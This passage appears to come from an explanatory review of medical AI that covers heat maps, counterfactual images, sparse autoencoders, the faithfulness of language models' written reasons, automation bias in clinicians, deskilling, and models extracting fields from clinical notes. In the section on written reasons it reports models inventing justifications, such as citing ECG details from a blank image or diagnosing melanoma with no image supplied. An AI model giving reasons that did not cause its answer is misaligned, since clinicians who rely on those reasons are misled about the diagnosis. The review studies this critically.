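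Comparing maps with the network's behaviour can also give unreliable results. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* restored chest X-rays bit by bit, starting with the parts each map ranked highest, and tracked how soon the network's prediction recovered. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, worse than random selection at 0.683, while a variant of integrated gradients scored 0.735. But visual inspection and another measure favoured Grad-CAM, so the researchers urge caution about the result. The findings may conflict because a partly hidden X-ray is unlike any image in the network's training data.

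### The right region for the wrong reason

In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks could still diagnose five conditions from chest X-rays with the relevant anatomy removed. They used 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. Some networks received whole images, some only the lungs, and some only images with the lungs blacked out.

The model still achieved an AUROC of at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia when a box around the lungs was blacked out in both training and testing. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia. The edges of the images must therefore have contained further cues to the diagnosis. A radiology resident who examined images without lungs found only 2 of the 35 conditions present,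 one of them an enlarged heart, which was still visible.

These networks could only use the edges. To find out what ordinary networks used, Sourget and colleagues tested networks trained on whole images on the altered ones. For all five conditions, these networks did better on images without the lungs than on images with only the lungs. This comparison somewhat overstates their reliance on the edges, because cutting closely around the lungs also removes the space where an effusion collects. Scores rose considerably when the researchers kept a box around the lungs instead. On an American collection, the networks trained on images without lungs scored between 0.51 and 0.63, so most of what they had learned didn't transfer.

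The study's glaucoma experiment is more informative about heat maps. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve and widens the cup, a hollow in the middle of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Doctors compare the cup's width with the disc's. A large disc alone isn't a sign of glaucoma, since some healthy people have one.

The glaucoma networks initially appeared sound because their AUROC was 0.78 with only the disc visible and 0.58 with the disc removed. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in only the images with glaucoma, the AUROC of the disc-only networks rose to 1.0. These networks evidently gave higher scores to larger discs, or at least to larger visible areas. This artificial test also exposed a ring of retina that the networks had never received in training, so it doesn't show how much disc size mattered in the original images.

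Sourget and colleagues used SHAP, which hides patches of the image in many combinations and scores each patch by its average effect on the output. The heat map highlighted the disc, but it would have done so whether the network measured the cup or only the disc, so it couldn't show which the network did. On chest X-rays, the same method did reveal that pacemakers raised the score for an enlarged heart. A person can recognise a pacemaker in a highlighted patch, but would have nothing to recognise if the network used scanner noise spread over the whole image.

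Some developers try to train the heat map itself. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, rewarded networks for producing maps that resembled an outline of the lungs. A follow-up, *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, reports that one network's F1 score rose from 0.899 to 0.931 with a related method.

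Neither study is good evidence that the networks stopped using the background. Both measured success partly with the same kind of map that they had trained the networks to keep inside the lungs. They also created altered copies of images before splitting the data into training and test sets, turning 1,345 viral pneumonia X-rays into 5,000, so versions of one X-ray may have appeared in both sets. The follow-up acknowledges that attention to the lungs doesn't guarantee attention to the disease, and the glaucoma result illustrates the problem.

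### Changing the picture instead of colouring it

A counterfactual image is a realistic copy of a picture, altered just enough to change the model's answer. If lightening a mole's colour changes the answer to "benign", the classifier was sensitive to dark pigment. Comparing the two images shows what changed, which a heat map can't.

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used this method on five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from similar-looking spots. For each classifier, they trained image generators to produce a more benign and a more malignant version of the same photograph. Two dermatologists compared thousands of these pairs, without knowing which was which, and recorded the differences. DeGrave had earlier led the study that swapped the markers on COVID-19 X-rays.

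Darker pigment in the spot was the most frequent difference for every classifier, and dermatologists use that sign too. The classifiers also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and to the photograph's colour balance, which no heat map could have isolated because it affects every pixel. One classifier treated darker pigment as more benign on close-up images taken through a skin microscope, a type of image it had never been trained on. The peer-reviewed version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), reports the same mixture of medical and undesirable cues.

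The dermatologists' counts show which cues the classifiers could use, but only roughly how much each one mattered. A difference may appear often because the classifier depends on it, because most photographs contain it, or because the generator can draw it easily. Both dermatologists could miss a subtle change that has a large effect on the score. The generator may also change two things at once, although the researchers modified the method so that it would learn to make only changes that affected the score.

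A 2026 study of tissue slides, *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, altered images of bowel cancer to raise or lower the predicted chance of microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair. As an outside check, it tested the altered images on classifiers built on three other foundation models, and their predictions also shifted in the intended direction.

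This makes it unlikely that the generator had just exploited a quirk of one network. But it doesn't prove that the altered features are medically sound, because models trained on similar slides can share a shortcut. The check could also mislead an auditor. If only one model relied on a certain cue, a faithful counterfactual would change that cue without affecting the other models' predictions, and the explanation would wrongly appear to have failed.

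Requiring counterfactuals to look realistic also limits what they can show. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal images* defines them as containing minimal, realistic and meaningful changes. Such changes suit a teaching image, but a network may use a faint pattern that is neither realistic nor meaningful to a doctor. A generator trained to make only natural-looking changes might never show that pattern.

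### Dictionaries of internal features

Sparse autoencoders start from the numbers inside the network. A network might summarise an X-ray as a list of 768 numbers, h, in which each number mixes many patterns. A sparse autoencoder learns a much longer dictionary of directions, d₁, d₂ and so on, and rebuilds each summary from a few of them:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant and most of the amounts a are zero for any one image. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt list and the use of too many entries. People then look at the images with the largest amount of each entry and try to name what they have in common.

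If the model computes the log-odds of a diagnosis as a weighted sum of the numbers in h, with weights w, then each dictionary entry adds aₖ(w · dₖ) to the log-odds, just as each feature added its own term in the three-feature model. Suppose an entry labeled "chest drain" adds 1.8 to the log-odds of collapsed lung, and the model's probability is 80%. Setting its aₖ to zero divides the odds by about 6, from 4:1 to roughly 2:3, and the probability falls to 40%. An auditor could repeat this for every patient with a drain.

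The names are the weak point because someone guesses them after training has chosen the entries, whereas in the three-feature model someone chose "breathing rate" and then measured it. An entry that seems to mean "chest drain" might respond to any tube, or to the portable scanner that hospitals use for very sick patients. The rebuilt list is also only approximate, and the part the dictionary fails to rebuild may contain the signal that mattered.

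Researchers have begun to build such dictionaries for medical images, and *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024) used one to write chest X-ray reports. A good report shows that the dictionary contains useful medical information. To show that a diagnosis depended on a named entry, researchers would have to add or remove the finding it names in real images, check that the entry responds to that finding and not to others that often occur with it, and check that changing the entry changes the diagnosis. Dermatologists have at least done a blinded review of the skin counterfactuals.

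### Written reasons

A language model's explanation is easier to read than any map or dictionary, but it is just more output from the same model. An explanation is faithful if it gives the considerations that determined the answer, which is separate from whether it is medically correct. A model could copy "?pneumonia" from the note and then justify the diagnosis with true statements about the cough and the breathing rate, even though neither was the reason for its answer.

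Clinicians' ratings, such as those in the study by Zhu and colleagues, mostly measure correctness and clarity. In another evaluation, reported by Healthcare in Europe, physicians found that a model often misdescribed a medical image or explained its diagnosis wrongly, even when it had chosen the right answer. In one photograph, it failed to recognise that two spots on an arm, seen from different angles, could have the same cause. The finding shows that a correct diagnosis does not prove correct reasoning, but not what produced the diagnosis. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, argues more broadly that common performance measures reveal little about how a model reaches its answer.

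To test faithfulness, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer and the explanation change together. The blank-image experiments were an extreme version of this test. GPT-5-mini, for example, cited ECG details when it received a blank picture, and those details can't have caused its diagnosis because they didn't exist.

Vohra's melanoma test shows a different kind of mismatch, between a correct description of the input and a diagnosis that didn't follow from it. The word "mole" changed Claude's answer, but in most of the replies that named melanoma, the reasoning stated that the image was missing. A doctor who read that reasoning would have caught the problem, so unfaithful reasoning can still be useful.

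The same approach would work for ordinary notes. Suppose a researcher deletes "?pneumonia" from 100 notes and the model's answer changes in 30 of them. If the model's original reasoning mentioned the doctor's suspicion in 12 of those 30 cases, it disclosed the cue that changed the answer 40% of the time. The other 70 notes don't count, because the reasoning can fairly omit a cue that didn't affect the answer. The blank-image tests show that models sometimes invent reasons, but they don't measure this rate. Most clinical requests include a real note or image, and a model may describe its reasons more faithfully when it has real evidence to use.

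Written reasons may also help a doctor notice an error, whether or not they reflect what the model used. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) studied how the format of an explanation affects physicians' diagnostic accuracy, which is a separate question from what caused the model's answer.

### Explanation or validation?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that current explanations can't justify a decision about an individual patient. They recommend validation instead, meaning thorough tests of whether a model works on the patients it will be used for. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work.

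The evidence supports doubts about heat maps. A doctor looking at one X-ray with one bright patch doesn't know whether the patch reflects the network or the heat-map method, or which finding inside the patch mattered. In *Solving the 'black box'*, Ridley reports that the group behind the radiologist comparison considers saliency maps not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

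DeGrave and colleagues put more weight on explanation, because understanding how a model works could help people predict and prevent its failures. Their audit supports this, but it used thousands of images, and explaining a single image is a very different task. Suppose a map reveals a shortcut in only 20% of the images where the network uses it. For a single patient, the map will miss the shortcut 80% of the time. If an auditor examines 20 such images and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it every time is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. This assumes that maps can reveal the shortcut at all. They may not reveal a cue such as scanner noise, however many images the auditor examines.

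Validation can also miss a shortcut that works at almost every hospital, such as the chest drain, because relying on it doesn't lower the average score. To find the problem, someone has to suspect the drain and then report accuracy separately for patients without one.

Explanations are a good source of such suspicions. On the COVID-19 X-rays, swapping the markers confirmed that a network could use them. For the pacemakers, Sourget and colleagues have only the highlighted patches as evidence, so the next step would be to compare accuracy in patients with and without a pacemaker. A hospital can act on that comparison even if the maps that prompted it were wrong for half of the images.

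This doesn't help a doctor deciding about one patient today. With the three-feature model, the doctor could count the breaths again and see the estimated risk fall from 18% to 10%. A model that diagnoses through named findings might allow a similar check, if those findings really determine its answer. With a heat map, the doctor's best option is to look at the X-ray.

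## Can clinicians catch the errors?

A doctor can check a model's answer in three ways: by looking at an image such as an X-ray, by recomputing the answer from its inputs, or by waiting for the outcome, which a further test can sometimes reveal sooner. The type of input determines which checks are possible and how long they take.

### What each check costs

The times in this table are rough estimates for one patient.

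| Answer to check | Recompute it | Look at the same evidence | Wait or test further |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURB-65 score | 1 minute | a few minutes to re-examine the patient | 30 days |
| Long QT interval on an ECG | 2 minutes with a ruler | the same 2 minutes | another ECG |
| Fracture on an X-ray | not possible | 1 minute | a CT scan, or another X-ray after a week or two |
| Transcript of a 15-minute consultation | not possible | 15 minutes, if the clinic kept the recording | a call to the patient |
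| Summary of a 300-page record | not possible | 5 hours, at a minute a page | an omission may come to light only after it causes harm |
| Dementia from a voice recording | not possible | a listener may not hear what the model used | memory tests, sometimes years of follow-up |
| Weak heart pumping from an ECG | not possible | no reader can see it | an ultrasound of the heart, half an hour or more |

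Rerunning a raw-input model doesn't count as recomputing, because it returns much the same answer whether that answer is right or wrong.

The summary is slow to check because it can leave things out. If it contains 20 statements, each linked to its source page, a doctor might confirm them all in ten minutes. But if it omits a penicillin allergy on page 212, the doctor can find the allergy only by reading the record, so the summary saves no time for a doctor who checks it fully.

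### Weak heart pumping, which no reader can see on an ECG

The ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. Doctors usually measure it with ultrasound, because a human reader can't determine it from an ECG. In 2019, Attia and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic trained a network on ECGs and ultrasounds from 44,959 patients to recognise an ejection fraction of 35% or less. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Expanding Universe of Cardio-Oncology*, the network reached an AUROC of 0.93 on 52,870 other patients. It flagged 86.3% of the patients with an ejection fraction that low (its sensitivity) and cleared 85.7% of the others (its specificity).

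Suppose a clinic runs this network on 10,000 patients, of whom 200 have weak pumping, and orders an ultrasound for everyone it flags.

| | Weak pumping | No weak pumping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, has an ultrasound | 173 | 1,401 | 1,574 |
| Not flagged, no ultrasound | 27 | 8,399 | 8,426 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The ultrasounds confirm 173 of the 1,574 flags, or 11%, and show the clinic that the rest were false alarms. The clinic doesn't find out about the 27 missed patients because they go home with the same negative result as 8,399 others.

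The clinic can't work out the number of missed patients from the confirmed cases either. Suppose the network finds only 60% of the patients with weak pumping there, perhaps because the ECG machines differ. The ultrasounds then confirm 120 of 1,521 flags, and the clinic misses 80 patients. But if the network worked as well as in the original study and only 139 patients had weak pumping, the ultrasounds would confirm 120 of 1,530 flags, almost the same result, and the clinic would miss just 19 patients.

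To tell these situations apart, the clinic has to scan some of the patients the network cleared. In the first example, only one in 312 of these patients has weak pumping. If the clinic scanned 500 at random, it would have about a one in five chance of finding no missed cases. It would need about 3,100 ultrasounds to find ten.

Missed cases can go unnoticed even when the disease becomes obvious within days. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a sepsis alert from the software company Epic that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone tested it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so the overall pattern was hard to notice.

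A confirmatory test doesn't always settle the positive cases. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* reports that patients whom Attia's network flagged despite a preserved ejection fraction were more likely to develop weak pumping later. Some of the 1,401 apparent false alarms may therefore be early warnings, which only follow-up can confirm. The ultrasound can also be inconclusive. *Artificial intelligence-enabled ECG for left ventricular diastolic function and filling pressure* (Lee, Ito and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that estimates how well the heart relaxes and fills. Its test patients included 55,248 whose ultrasound results were unclear.

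Attia's group later tested its network prospectively in a randomised trial, according to *Applications, challenges and future directions of artificial intelligence in cardio‐oncology*. A trial like this can show whether alerts lead to more diagnoses than usual care. But it can't show how many cases the network misses unless patients without an alert also have an ultrasound.

Newer networks look for several conditions at once. EchoNext, from 2025, detects structural heart disease, which includes weak pumping, thickened heart walls and faulty valves. Its developers used more than a million pairs of ECGs and ultrasounds from eight New York hospitals, and it reached an AUROC of 0.85. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence brings AI-powered heart disease detection to doctors* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved it and that doctors will be able to use it through a popular medical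 AI service.

In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) independently tested EchoNext-Mini, a related model that the developers released publicly. On 45,878 patients in Boston, its AUROC was 0.790, not far below the 0.820 on the developers' own test data. Its probabilities for individual conditions were much less accurate. Its average predicted probability of a seriously narrowed aortic valve was 40%, but only 5% of patients had one. For fluid around the heart, the average was 39% and the true share was 0.6%.

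The probabilities were also far too high on the developers' own test data, so the new hospital wasn't the cause. A simple adjustment based on how common each condition was in the training data largely corrected them. But a doctor who sees "40%" for one patient can't tell that it needs correcting, because the patient either has the condition or doesn't.

All the patients in Otabor's study had an ultrasound because a clinician had ordered one, and 47% had structural heart disease. Otabor and colleagues recognise that the study therefore can't show how many cases the model would miss among people nobody thought to scan. Most of the ultrasound records also didn't grade the narrowing of the aortic valve, and the original rules counted a missing grade as healthy. When the researchers checked other measurements, they found the condition in 278 patients whom that rule would have counted as healthy,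 about one in eight of all the cases.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

When clinicians can look at the evidence, they may still accept a wrong answer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice against evidence one could have checked. The best-known experiment in radiology is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

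| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps are too large to dismiss, but they overstate the harm from wrong advice. They compare readings made after wrong suggestions with readings made after correct ones, not with unaided readings, so they include any help radiologists got from correct suggestions. The readings also had no consequences for patients, and real systems are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40.

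In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and its cases included unusually many AI errors, but it suggests that cancers missed by the AI remain a problem even when a person looks at every image, because readers may search less carefully where the AI has marked nothing.

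Experience may help with false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). When the AI wrongly marked a harmless variation, inexperienced readers rated only 7 of 30 scans as unremarkable, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable with or without AI. But a hospital can't assume that its senior staff won't be misled. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, with 140 participants, found that years of experience didn't reliably predict who would benefit from AI on chest X-rays.

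*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. The researchers gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be a cause. They judged two cases without AI and six with it, and three of those six used predictions from a deliberately biased model. About half the clinicians also received heat maps as explanations.

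Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density. Clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI, and the table shows the change from that baseline.

| | No heat map | Heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
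| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, clinicians who received heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heat maps may have done nothing or may have recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. Even a 7.2-point gain would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

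Training in how to use AI hasn't prevented the problem either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course. They worked on six written cases and could consult GPT-4o. Half received its unaltered suggestions, and the other half received suggestions with serious errors in three of the cases. Physicians given the faulty advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. About 70% of participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice may have been larger. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

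A warning about the particular case may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, tested 72 AI-trained physicians with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations for six cases, again with errors in three. One group received only the recommendations. The other also received the model's general benchmark score and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was an average across three language models from different families.

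The group with warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warnings rely on other models, so they help only when those models don't make the same mistake. If a note wrongly lists a penicillin allergy, all three models would probably miss the error.

Doctors defer to human experts as well as to machines. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to AI or to a human expert.

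All these experiments used test cases, mostly with planted errors, and doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a randomised trial in real clinics, looked for signs that physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments. A classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing their notes from those of physicians without the chatbot. This suggests that the physicians did little copying, though it could also mean that they made little use of what the chatbot provided.

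### Where AI has helped

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial compared AI-supported reading with the usual reading by two radiologists in 105,934 women. According to Sánchez, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and AI reduced the reading workload by 44%.

The MASAI researchers also counted the cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which include many of those that screening had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result makes a large increase in missed cancers unlikely. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm.

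AI has also helped doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. During a colonoscopy, the software marks suspicious spots on the live video. In one trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without. In another, with 1,058 patients, the shares were 29.1% and 20.3%.

In these trials, clinicians did better with AI than without it, but no group relied on AI alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) included that comparison. Fifty physicians worked through complex written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

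The trial didn't establish why, but Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have written poor prompts or rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Results may be better when information arrives gradually, as it does in a consultation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a later trial of this kind in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance.

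In principle, a doctor and a model together can outperform either alone if they make different mistakes. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared nine physicians with a model that detects acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition, on chest X-rays. The physicians had a sensitivity of 72.7% and a specificity of 83.8%, while the model had 78.9% and 86.4%. If their errors were independent and a positive reading from either counted as a diagnosis, together they would miss 0.273 × 0.211 ≈ 5.8% of cases.

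But the physician and the model together would correctly clear only 0.838 × 0.864 = 72% of the patients without the condition, so someone would have to resolve many more false alarms. It is also optimistic to assume that their errors are independent, because a faint X-ray is hard for both to read. The assumption is even less realistic if the physician sees the model's answer first.

### Why the results differ

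Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when the task is narrow and the output is easy to check. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds, but a doctor checking a suggested diagnosis for a complex case has to redo much of the reasoning. This explanation is plausible but untested. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

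Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, because both MASAI and the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues used mammograms. The share of wrong advice also matters. In Jabbour's study, the standard model added 2.9 points to clinicians' accuracy without heat maps, and the biased model removed 11.3. If a fraction w of predictions came from the biased model, the average effect would be zero when

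2.9 × (1 − w) = 11.3 × w,

which gives w = 0.20. By this rough calculation, clinicians would gain on average as long as fewer than one in five predictions were biased. A screening system that is rarely wrong can therefore help overall, even if radiologists often follow its mistakes.

An average gain can hide harm to one group. If a model is biased only for patients aged 80 or over, who make up 10% of the total, a 2.9-point gain for the other patients and an 11.3-point loss for this group average to 0.9 × 2.9 − 0.1 × 11.3 = +1.5 points. The hospital would see an improvement even though diagnosis got worse for its oldest patients.

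The order of work may also matter, because a reading that a clinician records before seeing the AI's answer can't simply copy it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with AI. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7%. With a heat map added, it was 88.5%, which wasn't a significant further gain. The study didn't compare this order with showing the AI's answer first, so it can't show that recording a reading first made the difference.

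Clinicians can also give up a correct first reading. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. Some changed their rating because they noticed a finding they had overlooked, others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Doctors can instead hold on to a wrong first diagnosis, as may have happened in Goh's trial. Recording a reading before seeing the AI output offers little protection when the task is detecting weak pumping from an ECG, because the doctor can't see the sign.

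### Do clinicians lose skill?

Clinicians can catch errors only if they keep the skill to do the task themselves. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. When working without AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after.

This result is worrying, but it doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill. Once they had the AI, they may have used it more for some patients than others, which would change who had a colonoscopy without it. Sánchez also points to seasonal changes and other trends as possible explanations.

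*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
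|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results after AI differed significantly from those before it. For the experienced doctors, however, the data are also consistent with a fall to about 23%. These doctors gained nothing while using the AI, so they may never have depended on it. The study also didn't count polyps under 5 mm, so it would not have shown a decline in doctors' ability to spot them, even though small adenomas accounted for most of the benefit in the trial with 685 patients.

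AI may even help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better on quality measures when working independently. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. All three colonoscopy studies measured how well doctors found growths without AI, but none tested whether doctors who had used AI for months could still recognise when it was wrong.

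## Does it help to have a language model extract the features first?

A language model can fill in the fields of the form, and a simple formula can then make the prediction from them. This design falls between filling in the form by hand and giving a model the raw input. The doctor again has a short list of findings to check, as long as the list is right.

### From the note to the fields

McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023), in *CHiLL*, built an early version. An expert writes yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient has an enlarged heart. A program splits the patient's notes into pieces of up to 512 tokens and puts every question to a language model about every piece. For each question it calculates

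feature = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each word as its answer. The highest value from any piece becomes the feature, and a logistic regression learns from past patients how much weight each feature deserves. Taking the highest value works well for a finding that the notes mention only once. It works badly for a penicillin allergy that one note records by mistake and a later note corrects, because the mistaken "yes" wins.

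Current language models can take in a whole note at once and copy out the words that support each answer. For the 71-year-old with suspected pneumonia, the fields might look like this:

| Field | Value | Words in the note |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion | yes | "Wife says muddled last night, clear this morning" |
| Home oxygen | yes | "Home oxygen" |
| Doctor suspects pneumonia | yes | "?pneumonia" |
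| Penicillin allergy | not stated | none |

Extracting the features first restores several of the form's safeguards. A doctor who reads the quotation and finds the patient lucid can change "confusion" to "no", which lowers the CURB-65 score from 4 to 3. The missing allergy information is visible as a gap. The doctor's suspicion has its own field, so a hospital that wants an independent opinion can leave that field out of the calculation.

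Readers can see that a note lacks information only if the extraction form allows a blank. In a lung-disease study described below, the instructions for a question about hospital admissions told the models to answer "no" if the note mentioned none. That rule is sensible for a research database, but it records missing information as a negative finding. *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in findings that a language model extracted from captions of skin photographs. Even when the form allows a blank, a model may fill in an answer, as Claude did when it diagnosed melanoma without an image.

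Ordinary software can confirm that the words a model quotes are in the note, but not that they justify its answer. There is often nothing to quote for a "no" or "not stated", so a doctor can confirm those answers only by reading the whole note. Even a perfect extraction will reproduce a mistyped breathing rate or a false statement in the note, because nobody has checked the note against the patient.

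### How often are the fields right?

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Chen, Maddali and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on notes from 100 patients at a Stanford clinic for interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs. The models answered ten yes-or-no questions about each patient's diagnosis, treatment and progress. Three specialists answered the same questions and then agreed on the right answers.

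The best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, got 97.5% of the 1,000 answers right. The specialists' individual answers matched the agreed ones 96.2% of the time on average. This comparison favours the specialists, since they had helped decide which answers counted as right.

Accuracy depended heavily on the question. Nearly every model was almost perfect on whether the patient had sarcoidosis, which doctors usually confirm with a biopsy and record plainly. Accuracy was generally between 80% and 90% on whether breathing symptoms had got worse. Some notes described a worse cough in one section and a stable patient in another, often because someone had copied old text forward. The specialists also disagreed more on this question. Choosing one of several lung diseases was also harder than answering yes or no, and gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell to 91.1%.

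An accuracy of 97% per field sounds safe, but a prediction uses several fields. If each of ten fields is right 97% of the time and the errors are independent, the share of patients with all ten right is

0.97¹⁰ = 0.74.

If a language model extracts 10 fields per patient, each with 97% accuracy, and its errors are independent, about one patient in four has at least one wrong field. With 29 fields, only 41% of patients would have a fully correct record. Errors probably aren't independent, because a long, contradictory note is likely to cause several at once. With 10 fields, 97% of records would be fully correct if all the errors fell on the same patients, and 70% would be if no patient had more than one error. To find out where it falls in that range, a hospital has to count errors per patient as well as per field.

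The effect of a wrongly extracted field depends on the scoring formula. In CURB-65, a false "yes" for confusion adds one point, which moves a patient whose correct score is 2 into the high-risk band but doesn't change the band for a patient whose correct score is 3.

A much larger list of fields gave worse results. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on whether each of 380 notes from two American institutions showed any of 29 conditions, such as diabetes, depression or kidney failure. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, had the highest F1 score, 72.5%. It found 75.6% of the conditions that the human readers had recorded, and 69.7% of its "yes" answers were correct.

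Plain accuracy would not have shown this, because the readers marked an average of 15% of the conditions as present, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 85% of the time. Llama's figures imply that it was right about 91% of the time, with 2.5 wrong fields per patient.

Three models took part in both studies, so the difference between the results can't come mainly from the choice of model:

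| Model | Lung study: true "yes" answers found | Lung study: "yes" answers correct | 29 conditions: true "yes" answers found | 29 conditions: "yes" answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94.8% | 91.5% | 60.9% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 95.7% | 64.4% | 78.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.3% | 95.0% | 66.2% | 78.5% |

The instructions are a likely cause. After simple questions performed poorly, Chen's group wrote detailed rules for each question, including which drugs and scan findings counted as evidence of lung disease, and revised them until GPT-4o made no mistakes on ten practice notes. Mukherjee's group used the same basic prompt for all 29 conditions and didn't specify whether an illness in the patient's past counted.

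Part of the gap may also come from mistakes in the answer key that made correct model outputs look wrong. A medical student labelled one institution's notes and a first-year radiology resident labelled the other's, with a senior radiologist checking samples. No two people labelled the same notes independently, so the researchers couldn't measure how often they would have agreed.

Results also varied between conditions. The GPT and Claude models had F1 scores of about 93% for high blood pressure but only 76% to 77% for drug abuse, which just nine patients had. All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, but in the lung study Claude 3.7 Sonnet found only 79.6% of the true "yes" answers, compared with 91.3% for its predecessor.

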